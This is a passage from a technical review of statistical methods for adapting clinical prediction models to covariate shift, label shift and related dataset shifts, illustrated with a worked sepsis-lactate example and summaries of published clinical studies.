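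If the source data contain no patients of a kind found in the target population, reweighting cannot help. The classifier will easily identify these patients as belonging to the target, but their outcomes are unknown and the source has no similar patients to weight more heavily, so any prediction for them is an extrapolation.

Features unrelated to the outcome can also reduce the effective sample size. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, note that a shift in an irrelevant feature changes the weights and can make weighted estimates more variable even when the weights are exactly right. For example, the lactate hospital might also include a billing code that is unrelated to lactate or sepsis and is carried by 10% of source patients and 90% of target patients. The code would multiply each patient's weight by either 9 or 0.11, reducing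 the effective sample size from 887 to 109 with no benefit to the estimate.

Analysts often reduce large weights by capping them or by raising all weights to a power between 0 and 1. Both methods increase stability but introduce some bias. If the lactate hospital capped its weights at 1, the weighted source would have a flag rate of 33.3%, well below 44%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that analysts usually settle on one exponent, so the final predictions don't reflect the uncertainty about how much correction was needed.

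### Estimating performance and refitting

A hospital can use the same weights to estimate how well its existing model will perform on the target patients, or to refit the model.

Performance can change under covariate shift even when every predicted risk remains correct. The lactate model's mean squared error is 0.107 in the source. Weighting raises it to 0.132 because flagged patients then count for more, and their outcomes are harder to predict. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature like this flag a prediction error modifier. If its distribution differs between source and target, an unweighted performance estimate from the source will generally be wrong for the target.

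Refitting the lactate model with the weights, however, does not change its predictions. The model estimates a separate risk for each value of the flag, and these stay at 32.9% and 6.7% after weighting. A model that gave every patient the same risk would change its estimate from 14% to 18.2%. A single risk cannot be right for both groups, so the best single value depends on the share of patients in each.

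Steingrimsson and colleagues demonstrated both uses in a simulation. The outcome followed a curve, Y = 1 + X + 0.5X², plus noise that increased with X, and target patients tended to have higher X. They fitted the correct curve and a straight line, each with and without weights, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs.

| Fitted model | True mean squared error in the target | Unweighted estimate from the source | Weighted estimate from the source |
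|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, fitted without weights | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Curve, fitted with weights | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Line, fitted without weights | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Line, fitted with weights | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

The weighted estimates of performance were accurate in every case, while the unweighted estimates were far too optimistic. Refitting with the weights reduced the line's error from 66.3 to 58.0 but made the curve slightly worse. The weighted line follows the curve more closely at high values of X and less closely at low ones, so its error in the source rose from 34.5 to 43.6. The simulation used a correctly specified model for the weights and met both assumptions by construction, so it shows the method at its best.

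The pattern agrees with a theorem that Hidetoshi Shimodaira proved in 2000 for models with a fixed number of parameters. If such a model can represent the true P(Y|X), ordinary fitting converges to it as the data grow, whatever the mix of patients. If it can't, ordinary fitting converges to the best approximation for the source population, and weighted fitting converges to the best one for the target population.

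Several studies have found little need to weight flexible models such as large neural networks, because these models come closer to representing any relationship. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show that good fit, rather than flexibility itself, reduces the need for weighting. They analysed kernel ridge regression, a method that covers both simple and highly flexible models. When the model could not represent the true function, the weights still determined which approximation it converged to, however flexible it was. They also found that capping the weights can speed up convergence if the cap is well chosen.

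These results apply to large samples. In a small sample, even a model of the right form has estimation error. Weighting may reduce that error for the kinds of patients most common in the target population, or increase it by lowering the effective sample size. When developers choose between models, ordinary cross-validation picks the one that performs best on source patients, so Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend weighting the validation errors too.

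### Covariate shift on a reduced set of features

Whether covariate shift holds depends on which features X contains. In the lactate hospital, it holds for the flag and admission type together but fails for the flag alone. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, proves that covariate shift normally stops holding when someone drops or compresses features.

Let T(X) be a reduced version of X, such as a subset of the variables, a score or a yes/no flag. Suppose that covariate shift holds for X. Tasche's theorem states that P(Y|T(X)) also stays the same for every possible target with overlap if and only if

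P(Y|T(X)) = P(Y|X)

in the source. T(X) is then *sufficient* for the outcome: once T(X) is known, the rest of X adds nothing to the prediction.

If the discarded features add no information about the outcome beyond T(X), a change in their mix cannot alter the risk given T(X). To prove the converse, Tasche considers targets made up of a single group of source patients, such as women over 80. Selecting patients by their features does not change the risk for given features, so each target differs from the source only by covariate shift. If P(Y|T(X)) is also unchanged in every possible group, then T(X) already predicts the correct outcome rate in each of them, so the discarded features carry no further information.

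The label shift assumption does not have this weakness. If the features as a whole have the same distribution among septic patients in both periods, then any summary of them does too, and the same is true for patients without sepsis. An analyst can therefore compress the features in any way without breaking the assumption, although the estimates may become less precise.

The lactate flag itself compresses the data, since it records only whether lactate is above a limit. If target patients have more very high values, the risk among flagged patients will rise even if the risk at each lactate level is unchanged. Tasche gives an example with a continuous marker that averages 0 in negative cases and 1.5 in positive cases, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. In the source, 30% of cases are positive, and in the target, the marker averages 2.5 overall. Averaging the correct risk at each marker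 value gives a target rate of 76%. Replacing the marker with a flag for values above 0.75, and assuming that the risks with and without the flag are unchanged, gives only 56%.

The true risk P(Y|X) is a sufficient summary even though it is a single number, and so is any score from which it can be recovered exactly. A yes/no flag made from a continuous predictor is almost never sufficient. However, the theorem covers all possible targets, so an insufficient summary may still keep the same relationship with the outcome in a particular target.

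#### Recorded variables that the model leaves out

A model may reasonably omit a recorded variable because it arrives too late for the prediction or because the developers want a short bedside score. Tasche's theorem implies that the hospital should not automatically omit that variable from the weights as well. Steingrimsson and colleagues likewise observe that making P(Y|X) stable may require far more variables than are worth including in the model.

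Suppose the lactate hospital did record admission type in both periods but still wants a model that uses only the flag. The weights based on flag and type together are 0.5 for type 0 (0.40/0.80) and 3 for type 1 (0.60/0.20). The 280 flagged source patients include 160 of type 0, of whom 32 had sepsis, and 120 of type 1, of whom 60 did. After weighting, they count as 440 flagged patients, of whom 196 had sepsis. The refitted risk is 44.5%, which is correct, whereas weights based on the flag alone would have left it at 32.9%. However, the effective sample size is 500 with the combined weights, compared with 887 with the flag-only weights.

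The hospital could also have found the problem before any target outcomes arrived. Suppose covariate shift holds on the full set of features. Tasche shows that it then holds on the reduced set for a given target exactly when the full weights and the outcome are independent among source patients with the same reduced features. They are not independent here, because flagged source patients with sepsis have an average weight of 2.13 and the others average 1.30. This check cannot detect a change in the mix of patients on a variable that nobody recorded.

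This advice is in tension with the earlier warning about irrelevant features, because including more variables makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible but also makes the weights more extreme. The solution is to drop only variables that are irrelevant to the outcome. Removing the billing code from the weights does no harm, but removing admission type gives the wrong answer.

Jiao and colleagues try to make this choice automatically. Their method learns a small set of features from the source outcomes, estimates the weights on those features, and then fits a weighted model. Across six synthetic and real datasets, it had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. But the learned features can leave out useful information, and their relationship with the outcome may then differ between source and target. Their error bound includes a term for this loss of information.

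### Tests on clinical data

*Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) tested weighting on 166,394 heart attack patients from SWEDEHEART, a Swedish national registry. "Case-mix shift" is the paper's term for covariate shift. The models used age, sex, diabetes, atrial fibrillation, body mass index, kidney function and the heart's pumping capacity to predict cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge, which happened to 351 patients (0.21%).

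Unlike in the setting described so far, Elayan and colleagues could also train on the target patients' outcomes, and they tested whether adding older data helped. They gave every target patient a weight of 1. Source patients received weights from a logistic regression on the same seven variables, capped at 1, so that unrepresentative source patients counted for less and no patient counted more than once. They compared the weighted model with an unweighted model trained on everyone and another trained only on target patients.

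The shifts were created by dividing patients by age. In the partial shift, source patients were aged 18 to 80 and target patients 57 to 103. In the complete shift, all source patients were over 75 and all target patients were 75 or younger. Each shift had two versions, one with about 70,000 target patients and one with 20,000, which is fewer than the 33,123 required by a sample size formula.

The main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme, as happens with overfitting. Elayan and colleagues used 200 bootstrap samples to correct the slope for the optimism of testing a model on its own training data.

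- In the partial shift with 20,000 target patients, the weighted model had a slope of 0.98, the closest to 1 of the three approaches.
- In the partial shift with 73,660 target patients, training on the target alone did slightly better, with a slope of 0.95 against 0.92 for weighting.
- In the complete shift, the weighted and target-only models were identical, with slopes of 0.77 for the smaller target sample and 0.94 for the larger one.

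The complete shift is a clear case of failed overlap. The classifier separated the two age groups perfectly, the source weights added up to zero, and the weighted model became the target-only model. Without target outcomes, there would have been nothing left to train on. (Elayan and colleagues use "effective sample size" for the sum of the weights, which does not account for the precision lost when weights are unequal.)

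The benefit was also limited to calibration. In both versions of the partial shift, the unweighted model trained on everyone ranked patients best. Elayan and colleagues recommend using their method routinely because it also did well when they introduced no shift. They say it carries no penalty, but the result with 73,660 target patients suggests a small one. The test also favoured weighting. Age was one of the seven predictors, so dividing patients by age left P(Y|X) unchanged by design, which is not guaranteed in real hospitals.

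Evidence from real differences between hospitals is more mixed. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, describe a study by Gao and colleagues that weighted sepsis models for hospital patients, using only features from the target. AUROC improved consistently, but the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted risks) did not, particularly for complex models.

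In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied six groups of patients in the US, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They weighted each training group towards the typical patient population reported in a meta-analysis. Calibration improved in most settings and ranking hardly changed. However, the weights also used recurrence rates from the meta-analysis and so corrected for more than the mix of features, which means the improvement cannot be credited to covariate shift adjustment alone.

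The least encouraging result comes from psychiatry. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) predicted readmission within 30 days at four Boston hospitals in the same health system. At each hospital they trained logistic regressions and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they tested each model at all four. The average F1-score, which combines the share of readmissions a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.661 when models were tested at the hospital where they were trained and 0.616 when they were tested at the others. The patients differed between hospitals, with an average age of 35 at one and 46 at another, for example. Yet weighting on all the predictors produced almost no substantial improvement, and some results got worse.

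Ren and colleagues conclude that the hospitals differ in more than their mix of patients, and the fitted models support this. Each extra day in hospital was associated with 1.9% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General Hospital but 1.3% higher odds at Brigham and Women's. If P(Y|X) differs in this way, reweighting patients cannot correct the model.

The evidence is not conclusive, though. Ren and colleagues suggest that the relationship with length of stay may be U-shaped, and a straight line fitted to different parts of the same U can slope down at one hospital and up at another. Weighting should help the logistic regression in that case, because the model is too simple for the data. The random forests had less to gain from weighting, even if only P(X) had changed. Each model also had only 1,053 training cases, and unequal weights would have reduced the effective number further.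 A failure to improve can therefore mean that P(Y|X) changed, that the model didn't need weights, or that too few patients carried most of the weight.

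## Correcting for a change in how common the outcome is

Under label shift, sepsis becomes more or less common, but patients with and without sepsis look the same as before. The importance weight then depends on the outcome instead of the features. Each source patient with outcome y counts as q(y)/p(y) patients, where p(y) and q(y) are the shares of patients with that outcome in the source and the target. The hospital knows p(y) but has no target outcomes to calculate q(y), so it must take the new rate from elsewhere, such as a disease registry, or estimate it from the target patients' features.

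### From a new rate to new risks

Suppose the hospital has a figure for the new rate. Bayes' rule gives the risk for a target patient with features x:

Q(Y=1|x) = Q(x|Y=1) q(1) / [Q(x|Y=1) q(1) + Q(x|Y=0) q(0)]

Label shift allows P(x|y) to replace Q(x|y). With dozens of features P(x|y) would be very hard to estimate, but the fitted model makes this unnecessary. In the source, P(x|y) = P(y|x) P(x) / p(y), and after substitution P(x) cancels. The result is simplest in terms of odds:

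target odds = source odds × [q(1)/q(0)] / [p(1)/p(0)]

In the lactate example, the odds of sepsis in the source are 140 to 860, or 0.163. With the label shift estimate of 50.5%, the odds in the target are 1.02, which is 6.26 times as high. A flagged patient's odds rise by the same factor, from 0.489 to 3.07, a risk of 75.4%. An unflagged patient's odds rise from 0.071 to 0.447, a risk of 30.9%.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so the ranking of patients by risk and the AUROC stay the same. In a logistic regression, it adds a constant to the intercept, here 1.83, and the model needs no refitting. However, the formula starts from the model's own predicted risks, so any error in them carries over to the corrected risks.

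### Estimating the rate from a confusion matrix

Lipton and colleagues estimate the new rate from the predictions of a fixed classifier. The classifier sees only the features. If the features of septic patients have not changed, it must label the same proportion of them positive as before, and likewise for the other patients. With two classes this gives

q(1) = (target positive rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

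The false positive rate is the proportion of patients without the outcome whom the classifier labels positive. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiologists had published the same correction for screening tests by 1966. The equation solved earlier for the lactate hospital applies this correction, with the flag as the classifier: (0.44 − 0.219) / (0.657 − 0.219) = 50.5%.

The formula also explains why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true pneumonia rate in January was higher than the 5% of patients their model labelled positive. In August the model labelled only about 0.1% of patients positive, so its false positive rate can hardly exceed 0.1%. Nearly all the January positives must therefore be real cases, and if the model finds only half of all cases, the true rate is about 10%.

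With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per predicted class:

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w(y), with w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

Each entry p(ŷ, y) of the confusion matrix is the fraction of source patients whose true class is y and whom the classifier assigns to class ŷ. The hospital measures these fractions on source patients held out from training. Multiplying the target's prediction rates by the inverse of this matrix gives the weights.

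The method requires three conditions. First, P(X|Y) must be the same in the source and the target. Second, every outcome class in the target must also occur in the source, so a model trained in 2019 to distinguish the causes of pneumonia could not estimate what share of pneumonia cases in 2020 were caused by COVID-19. Third, the classifier's confusion matrix must be invertible, though the classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated.

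For two classes, invertibility only requires that the sensitivity differ from the false positive rate, but a model for a rare outcome can easily fail this requirement. The lactate model never predicts a risk above 32.9%, so with the usual cut-off of 50% it would label nobody septic, and both rates would be zero. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead of yes/no labels. The average predicted risk is 23.88% among septic source patients, 12.39% among the other source patients and 18.19% among target patients. These averages give the same estimate: (18.19 − 12.39) / (23.88 − 12.39) = 50.5%.

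With a third outcome class, the data may not determine the outcome proportions in the target, even when label shift holds and P(X|Y) is known exactly. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2023) gives such an example with three outcomes and one yes/no feature. The second outcome could make up anything from almost none of the target to about 15% of it, because a single flag rate cannot determine two unknown proportions. In general, the features need to take at least as many distinct values as the outcome.

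An invertible matrix can still give an imprecise estimate. In the lactate example, dividing by 0.438 turns an error of 1 percentage point in the flag rate into an error of 2.3 points in the sepsis rate. With 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients, the 95% interval for the sepsis rate runs from about 37% to 64%. If the flag were present in 30% of septic patients and 22% of the others, an error of 1 point in the flag rate would become 12.5 points in the sepsis rate. Lipton and colleagues prove a general error bound that grows as the matrix gets closer to being non-invertible, and their algorithm makes no correction when the matrix is too close. The algorithm also sets negative weights to zero. Negative weights can arise by chance when a class is rare in the target, but they can also be a sign that the label shift assumption does not hold.

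### Estimating the rate by maximum likelihood

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed another method in 2002, which uses the predicted risks themselves. It is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a procedure that alternates between filling in missing data and re-estimating the quantity of interest:

1. Start with the source rate as the estimate of the target rate.
2. Correct every target patient's risk to the current estimate, using the odds formula.
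3. Take the average of the corrected risks as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the lactate example, the estimate starts at 14%, rises to 18.2%, 22.6% and 26.9% over the first three rounds, reaches 45.0% after ten and settles at 50.5%. The first round averages the unadjusted risks, so 18.2% is the covariate shift estimate. Later rounds move the estimate towards the label shift answer, and stopping partway through them would give a figure that neither assumption supports.

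The algorithm looks for the outcome rates that make the observed target features most probable. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, write the quantity to be maximised as

Σₖ log Σ_y [p(y|xₖ) / p(y)] q(y)

where k runs over the target patients. They prove that this function is concave, so it has no false peaks at which the algorithm could get stuck.

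With a single flag, maximum likelihood and the confusion matrix give the same estimate, because the flag rate is the only information. A model with many features produces a range of risks. A yes/no confusion matrix treats a patient at 51% the same as one at 99%, whereas maximum likelihood uses the difference between them. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) attribute the matrix method's lower precision to this loss of information. In their experiments with simulated data and standard image collections, maximum likelihood's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower in some settings.

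This method requires the risks to be calibrated in the source. Garg and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the estimate converges to the true rate if the risks are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. The model does not have to use all the available information, so the lactate model, which is crude but calibrated, can be used.

Their analysis shows that maximum likelihood can misestimate how common the outcome is when the model is uncalibrated. Suppose half of the source patients are ill, and a classifier correctly identifies 80% of the ill and 80% of the healthy but assigns 90% probability to every prediction. If 80% of target patients are ill, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to 72.5%. Inverting the confusion matrix gives the correct 80%, because it uses the classifier's measured accuracy instead of its predicted probabilities. The bias is proportional to the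 size of the shift, so a test on unshifted data would not reveal it.

Neural networks are often miscalibrated. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number. Alexandari and colleagues found that this often left the average prediction for a class too high or too low. They recommend also adding a separate constant for each class, which with two classes amounts to fitting a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's log-odds (Platt scaling). They estimate p(y) as the average calibrated prediction in held-out source data rather than the observed outcome rate. If the observed rate were used and it differed from the average prediction, the algorithm would estimate a shift even when none had occurred.

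They compared the methods on retinal photographs labelled with five grades of diabetic retinopathy. In the source data, 73% of the images were healthy. They resampled the test images so that either 50% or 90% were healthy, without changing the mix of grades among the diseased ones. The figures below are medians over 100 trials, each with 1,500 calibration images. The matrix method here uses predicted probabilities.

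| | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the weights, confusion matrix | 0.434 | 0.026 |
| Squared error of the weights, maximum likelihood without calibration | 0.197 | 0.057 |
| Squared error of the weights, maximum likelihood with calibration | 0.195 | 0.010 |
| Gain in accuracy from correction without calibration | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Gain in accuracy from correction with calibration | 4.6 points | 3.7 points |

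Without calibration, maximum likelihood did worse than the confusion matrix in one of the two shifts. Calibration roughly doubled the accuracy gain in both shifts. It did so even where it barely improved the estimated weights, because the correction formula uses the predicted risks a second time.

Later work has focused on making estimates more precise and on handling outcomes that are not classes. Lee and colleagues estimate the average of an outcome, which may be continuous, with only a rough guess at how its distribution changed. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from such a guess and refines it in two further stages. Both methods still require P(X|Y) to be unchanged.

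### When the correction does harm

At the lactate hospital, flags rose because the mix of admissions changed. The true sepsis rate is 26%.

| | Average predicted risk | Risk with the flag | Risk without the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 26% | 44.5% | 11.4% |
| Model left unchanged | 18.2% | 32.9% | 6.7% |
| Label shift correction, rate estimated from the flags | 50.5% | 75.4% | 30.9% |
| Label shift correction, true rate of 26% supplied | 30.1% | 51.4% | 13.4% |

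The unchanged model underestimates a flagged patient's risk by 11.7 percentage points, while the full correction overestimates it by 30.9. If the hospital treated everyone with a predicted risk above 25%, using the corrected model would mean treating every patient, including the 56% who have no flag and a true risk of 11.4%.

Most of the error comes from the estimated sepsis rate. Type 1 patients have the flag more often whether or not they develop sepsis, so the flag became more common in both outcome groups. The estimator holds both groups' flag rates fixed, so it attributes all the extra flags to more sepsis. When the hospital supplies the true rate, the same formula does better than the unchanged model, though it is still wrong. The 95% interval of 37% to 64% excludes the true rate, so it does not reveal the error.

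Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive the error in general. With r for the weight that the correction gives to patients with the outcome, it is

Σᵤ P(Y=1|x,u) P(u|x) [P(x)/Q(x)] [r − Q(u)/P(u)]

The final bracket compares the weight used with the weight needed. Type 0 patients should count 0.5 times and type 1 patients 3 times, but the correction counts every septic patient 3.61 times. For flagged patients, type 0 contributes 22.6 points of the 30.9-point error and type 1 contributes 8.3.

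### When P(X|Y) is likely to stay the same

Label shift is most plausible when the disease causes the recorded signs and neither the disease nor its measurement has changed. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) call for verifying the causal direction before any correction. They also assume that the disease looks the same as before and that the images come from the same kind of equipment. A seasonal rise in pneumonia may come close to meeting these conditions if the organisms causing it and the kinds of people who fall ill stay the same.

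Sampling can also produce label shift. Developers who study a rare disease often collect a much higher proportion of cases than a clinic would see. If they choose patients at random within each outcome group, P(X|Y) is the same in their data as in the clinic, whatever the causal relationship between X and Y. The prior correction then undoes the distortion from sampling, and the developers may know how large it is.

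The correction is harder to justify for prognosis. A model that predicts death within a year from age and existing illness uses features that precede the outcome and help cause it. If deaths rise because the patients are older, both those who die and those who survive will tend to be older than before, so P(X|Y) changes. The model's original risk estimates may still be right, in which case the correction would make them wrong.

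Even in diagnosis, severity often changes along with prevalence. Suppose 39% of the septic patients in the source have septic shock, the most dangerous form, and that the flag is present in 90% of them but in only 50% of milder cases. These figures give the 65.7% flag rate among septic patients in the example. Now suppose milder cases become more common, so that sepsis doubles to 28% of patients and only 10% of septic patients are in shock. The flag rate among septic patients drops to 54%, and the overall flag rate rises only to 30.9%. The label shift estimate of prevalence is 20.5%, so the hospital would miss more than half of the increase. Treating shock as a separate outcome class would restore the label shift assumption, but the hospital would then need features beyond the single flag to tell three classes apart.

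Hospitals seldom differ only in prevalence. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested a model on mammograms from three sources. Malignant masses made up 36 of 78 cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a collection from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. Age affects how breast tissue looks on a mammogram, so the appearance of benign and malignant cases probably differed across the three sources.

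### Letting a few features change as well

If the hospital can name the features that changed along with the outcome, it can relax the assumption. In 2022 Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed sparse joint shift, in which the outcome and a few features T may change together, while the other features keep the same distribution among patients with the same outcome and the same T:

P(X|Y,T) = Q(X|Y,T)

Tasche gives the example of an infection test whose sensitivity and specificity may differ between two populations but be the same in both for people of a given age group and sex. Label shift is the special case in which T is empty.

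To estimate the new rate, the hospital splits both sets of patients into groups by T, applies the confusion matrix method within each group, and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the target. The odds formula also works within each group, using that group's old and new outcome rates.

If the lactate hospital had recorded admission type, this method would have given the right answer. Among type 0 patients, the flag is present in 50% of those with sepsis and 17.4% of those without. Their overall flag rate in the target is still 20%, which implies a sepsis rate of 8%. Among type 1 patients, the flag is present in 78.9% of those with sepsis and 48.4% of those without. Their overall flag rate in the target is 60%, which implies a sepsis rate of 38%. Since 40% of target patients are type 0 and 60% are type 1, the overall sepsis rate is 26%.

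Assuming covariate shift on the flag and admission type would have given the same result here as assuming sparse joint shift, but the two can give different results. Suppose an outbreak had also raised the sepsis rate among type 1 patients to 50% without changing how often septic and non-septic patients of that type have the flag. The overall flag rate among type 1 patients would then be 63.7%. Sparse joint shift would recover the 50%, but the covariate shift method would estimate 39.1% because it assumes that the risk of sepsis for a given flag and type has not changed.

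Adding features to T makes the assumption weaker and so safer. Tasche shows that if sparse joint shift holds for one choice of T, it also holds for any finer one. But each group becomes smaller, and fewer features remain to tell its patients apart. The shift has to be sparse because, if T included every feature, all patients in a group would look identical to the classifier, which would give them the same label, and the confusion matrix could not be inverted. Choosing T is the weak point, since Tasche regards finding it from data without prior knowledge as an open problem.

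*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) uses a regression model to let the outcome rate vary with a few chosen features. Its algorithm resembles that of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, but it fits the regression to the corrected risks instead of averaging them to get one rate. For an experiment on MIMIC hospital records, the paper picks age and sex as natural choices, because most of the other variables are symptoms and test results.

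#### A shift that fits every answer

Factorizable joint shift, which He, Yang and Wang proposed in 2021, looks like an attractive compromise between covariate shift and label shift. It requires the importance weight to be a product of one function of the features and one function of the outcome:

q(x,y) / p(x,y) = u(x) v(y)

This is covariate shift if v is constant and label shift if u is constant. With two outcome classes, the condition means that every patient's odds of the outcome change by the same factor, but it does not determine that factor. In the lactate example, a factor of 1 gives a sepsis rate of 18.2% and a factor of 6.26 gives 50.5%. Tasche proves that for any target rate between 0 and 100%, some factor will produce it, whatever the observed features. Unlabelled data therefore cannot identify the rate under this assumption.

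If the lactate hospital learned from another source that 26% of patients had sepsis, it could multiply everyone's odds by the same factor to bring the average predicted risk to 26%. A factor of about 1.70 gives risks of 45.3% with the flag and 10.8% without it, close to the true 44.5% and 11.4%. The label shift formula gave 51.4% and 13.4% from the same information because it calculated the factor from the old flag rates. The match is close partly because of the numbers chosen for this example, in which the true odds rose by a factor of 1.64 in one group and 1.81 in the other. With a different mix of admission types, the two factors could differ much more.

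### Tests on clinical data

Researchers usually test prevalence correction by resampling patients according to their outcome, which guarantees that the label shift assumption holds. Godau and colleagues did this for 30 medical image tasks, from chest X-rays to microscopy. They kept the class frequencies in the development data fixed and varied those in the deployment data until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally worsened as the gap between the two sets of frequencies grew, and temperature scaling did not fix this. Recalibrating on development data weighted to the new frequencies, with a constant for each class, kept the calibration error close to zero.

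This recalibration reduced the penalty for wrong decisions by an average of 25% in the 24 tasks with two classes. Some of the gain may come from repairing ordinary miscalibration, since the comparison was with networks that had no recalibration. Decision thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over to the new frequencies. Godau and colleagues supplied the new frequencies, sometimes with small errors, instead of estimating them from the images. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), also based on 30 medical tasks, reports that they can be estimated accurately from data. Only one of 53 published studies that used any of Godau and colleagues' datasets mentioned recalibration.

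*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tests a real change of hospital. It applies EchoNext-Mini, which predicts heart abnormalities from electrocardiograms, to patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor to the Boston database MIMIC-III. The model's predictions were far too high. For example, 5.1% of patients had aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but the average predicted risk was about 35 percentage points higher. Correcting only the intercept reduced the average error across twelve outputs from 25.1 percentage points to 1.4. It also made the model's Brier score better than that of a constant prediction for every individual abnormality.

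This success is weaker evidence about label shift between hospitals than it first appears, because the correction used the disease rates in the model's training data, not estimates for Boston. Such a correction makes sense if the released model behaved as though each abnormality affected half of all patients, as models typically do after training on artificially balanced data. In that case, the correction would mostly have removed a distortion introduced by training. Recalibrating on local outcomes worked about as well for most abnormalities and better for those whose local rate was furthest from the training rate, notably fluid around the heart.

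Accurate risks may still be of limited use when a disease is very rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, an altered lining of the gullet. Eleven teams trained models on 3,095 images, 158 of which showed such changes. The organisers scored the models at a more realistic ratio of 1 abnormal image to 100 normal ones. Several models separated the two kinds of image well, but for most of them only a small proportion of alarms were correct.

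If a detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 95% of its alarms are correct when half the images are abnormal, but only 15% are correct when the ratio of abnormal to normal images is 1 to 100. Prior correction would make the predicted probabilities reflect the 15%, but it could not raise that figure because it leaves the order of the images unchanged.

In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested the correction on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset in which 3% of images show the disease. When they resampled the test images to raise that rate to 20%, the correction estimated the new rate correctly and restored calibration. They then left the disease rate unchanged and raised the share of images from one manufacturer's scanners from 40% to 90%. Because the images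 looked different, the correction wrongly estimated that the disease rate had changed, and calibration became much worse than without the correction. The correction also failed when the disease rate and the scanners changed together.

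## Transforming or selecting features to keep a relationship stable

Weighting changes how much each patient counts but not the recorded values, so it cannot correct for the change of scanner in the PadChest experiment, where images of patients with the same diagnosis differed between scanners. Other remedies act on the features. A hospital can convert them to a common scale, train a neural network to compute new ones, or leave some out. The aim in each case is for the features to have the same relationship with the outcome in source and target.

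### Converting readings from one device to another

In the conditional shift version of the lactate example, the sepsis rate stays at 14%, but a new assay flags 40.5% of non-septic patients, up from 21.9%, and still flags 65.7% of septic ones. Of 1,000 target patients, 440 now have the flag and 92 of those have sepsis, so the risk given the flag falls from 32.9% to 20.9%. At least 160 of the 348 flagged patients without sepsis would not have been flagged under the old assay.

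The flag doesn't distinguish those 160 patients from the rest, so no formula applied to the flag alone can restore the old one. But the laboratory has the lactate values behind the flags. It can run the same blood samples on both assays, fit a curve that relates the two sets of values, and convert new values to the old scale before applying the limit. This requires no outcome data, but the curve must be the same for every patient, whether or not they have sepsis.

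That condition probably fails here. An assay that read high for every patient would also push septic patients over the limit if any were just below it. A rise confined to non-septic patients suggests a different fault, such as a reaction with a drug that few septic patients take. A single correction curve fitted to all patients would then lower the septic patients' values, which were already correct, and lower the other patients' values too little.

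The hospital could instead rerun stored source samples on the new assay. It already knows these patients' outcomes, so it can count the new flags in each outcome group and refit the model. The refitted risks would be 20.9% with the flag and 8.6% without it. This restores calibration if the samples have not degraded and the patients are otherwise unchanged. It does not restore the lost information, so the AUROC remains 0.626, compared with 0.719 under the old assay.

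Engineers sometimes know the form of the error in advance. Butler and colleagues give the example of electroencephalography, which records voltages on the scalp. The reference voltage can drift, adding roughly the same amount to the readings from neighbouring electrodes. Subtracting one electrode's reading from its neighbour's, or the average of all electrodes from each reading, cancels the error without any comparison between hospitals.

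#### Inferring the conversion without paired samples

If no one has measured the same samples on both devices, the hospital has to infer the conversion from two different groups of patients. *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* makes this possible by restricting how P(X|Y) may change. Within each outcome group, the features may move and stretch, but their distribution must otherwise keep its shape. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) states the condition, slightly modified, as follows: for each outcome y,

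W(y)X + b(y) in the source has the same distribution as X in the target

Here b(y) shifts the features and W(y) is an invertible matrix that rescales them. Both may differ between septic and non-septic patients, and P(Y) may change as well. Label shift is the special case in which the features are neither shifted nor rescaled. An analyst estimates the unknown quantities by transforming and reweighting the source patients until their overall feature distribution matches the target's.

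Whether this gives a unique answer depends on how tightly W and b are constrained. Suppose lactate averages 4 in septic patients and 2 in other patients, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If 14% of patients are septic, the overall average is 2.28. In the target data, the average is 2.52. Either the device now reads 0.24 too high, or the sepsis rate has risen to 26%.

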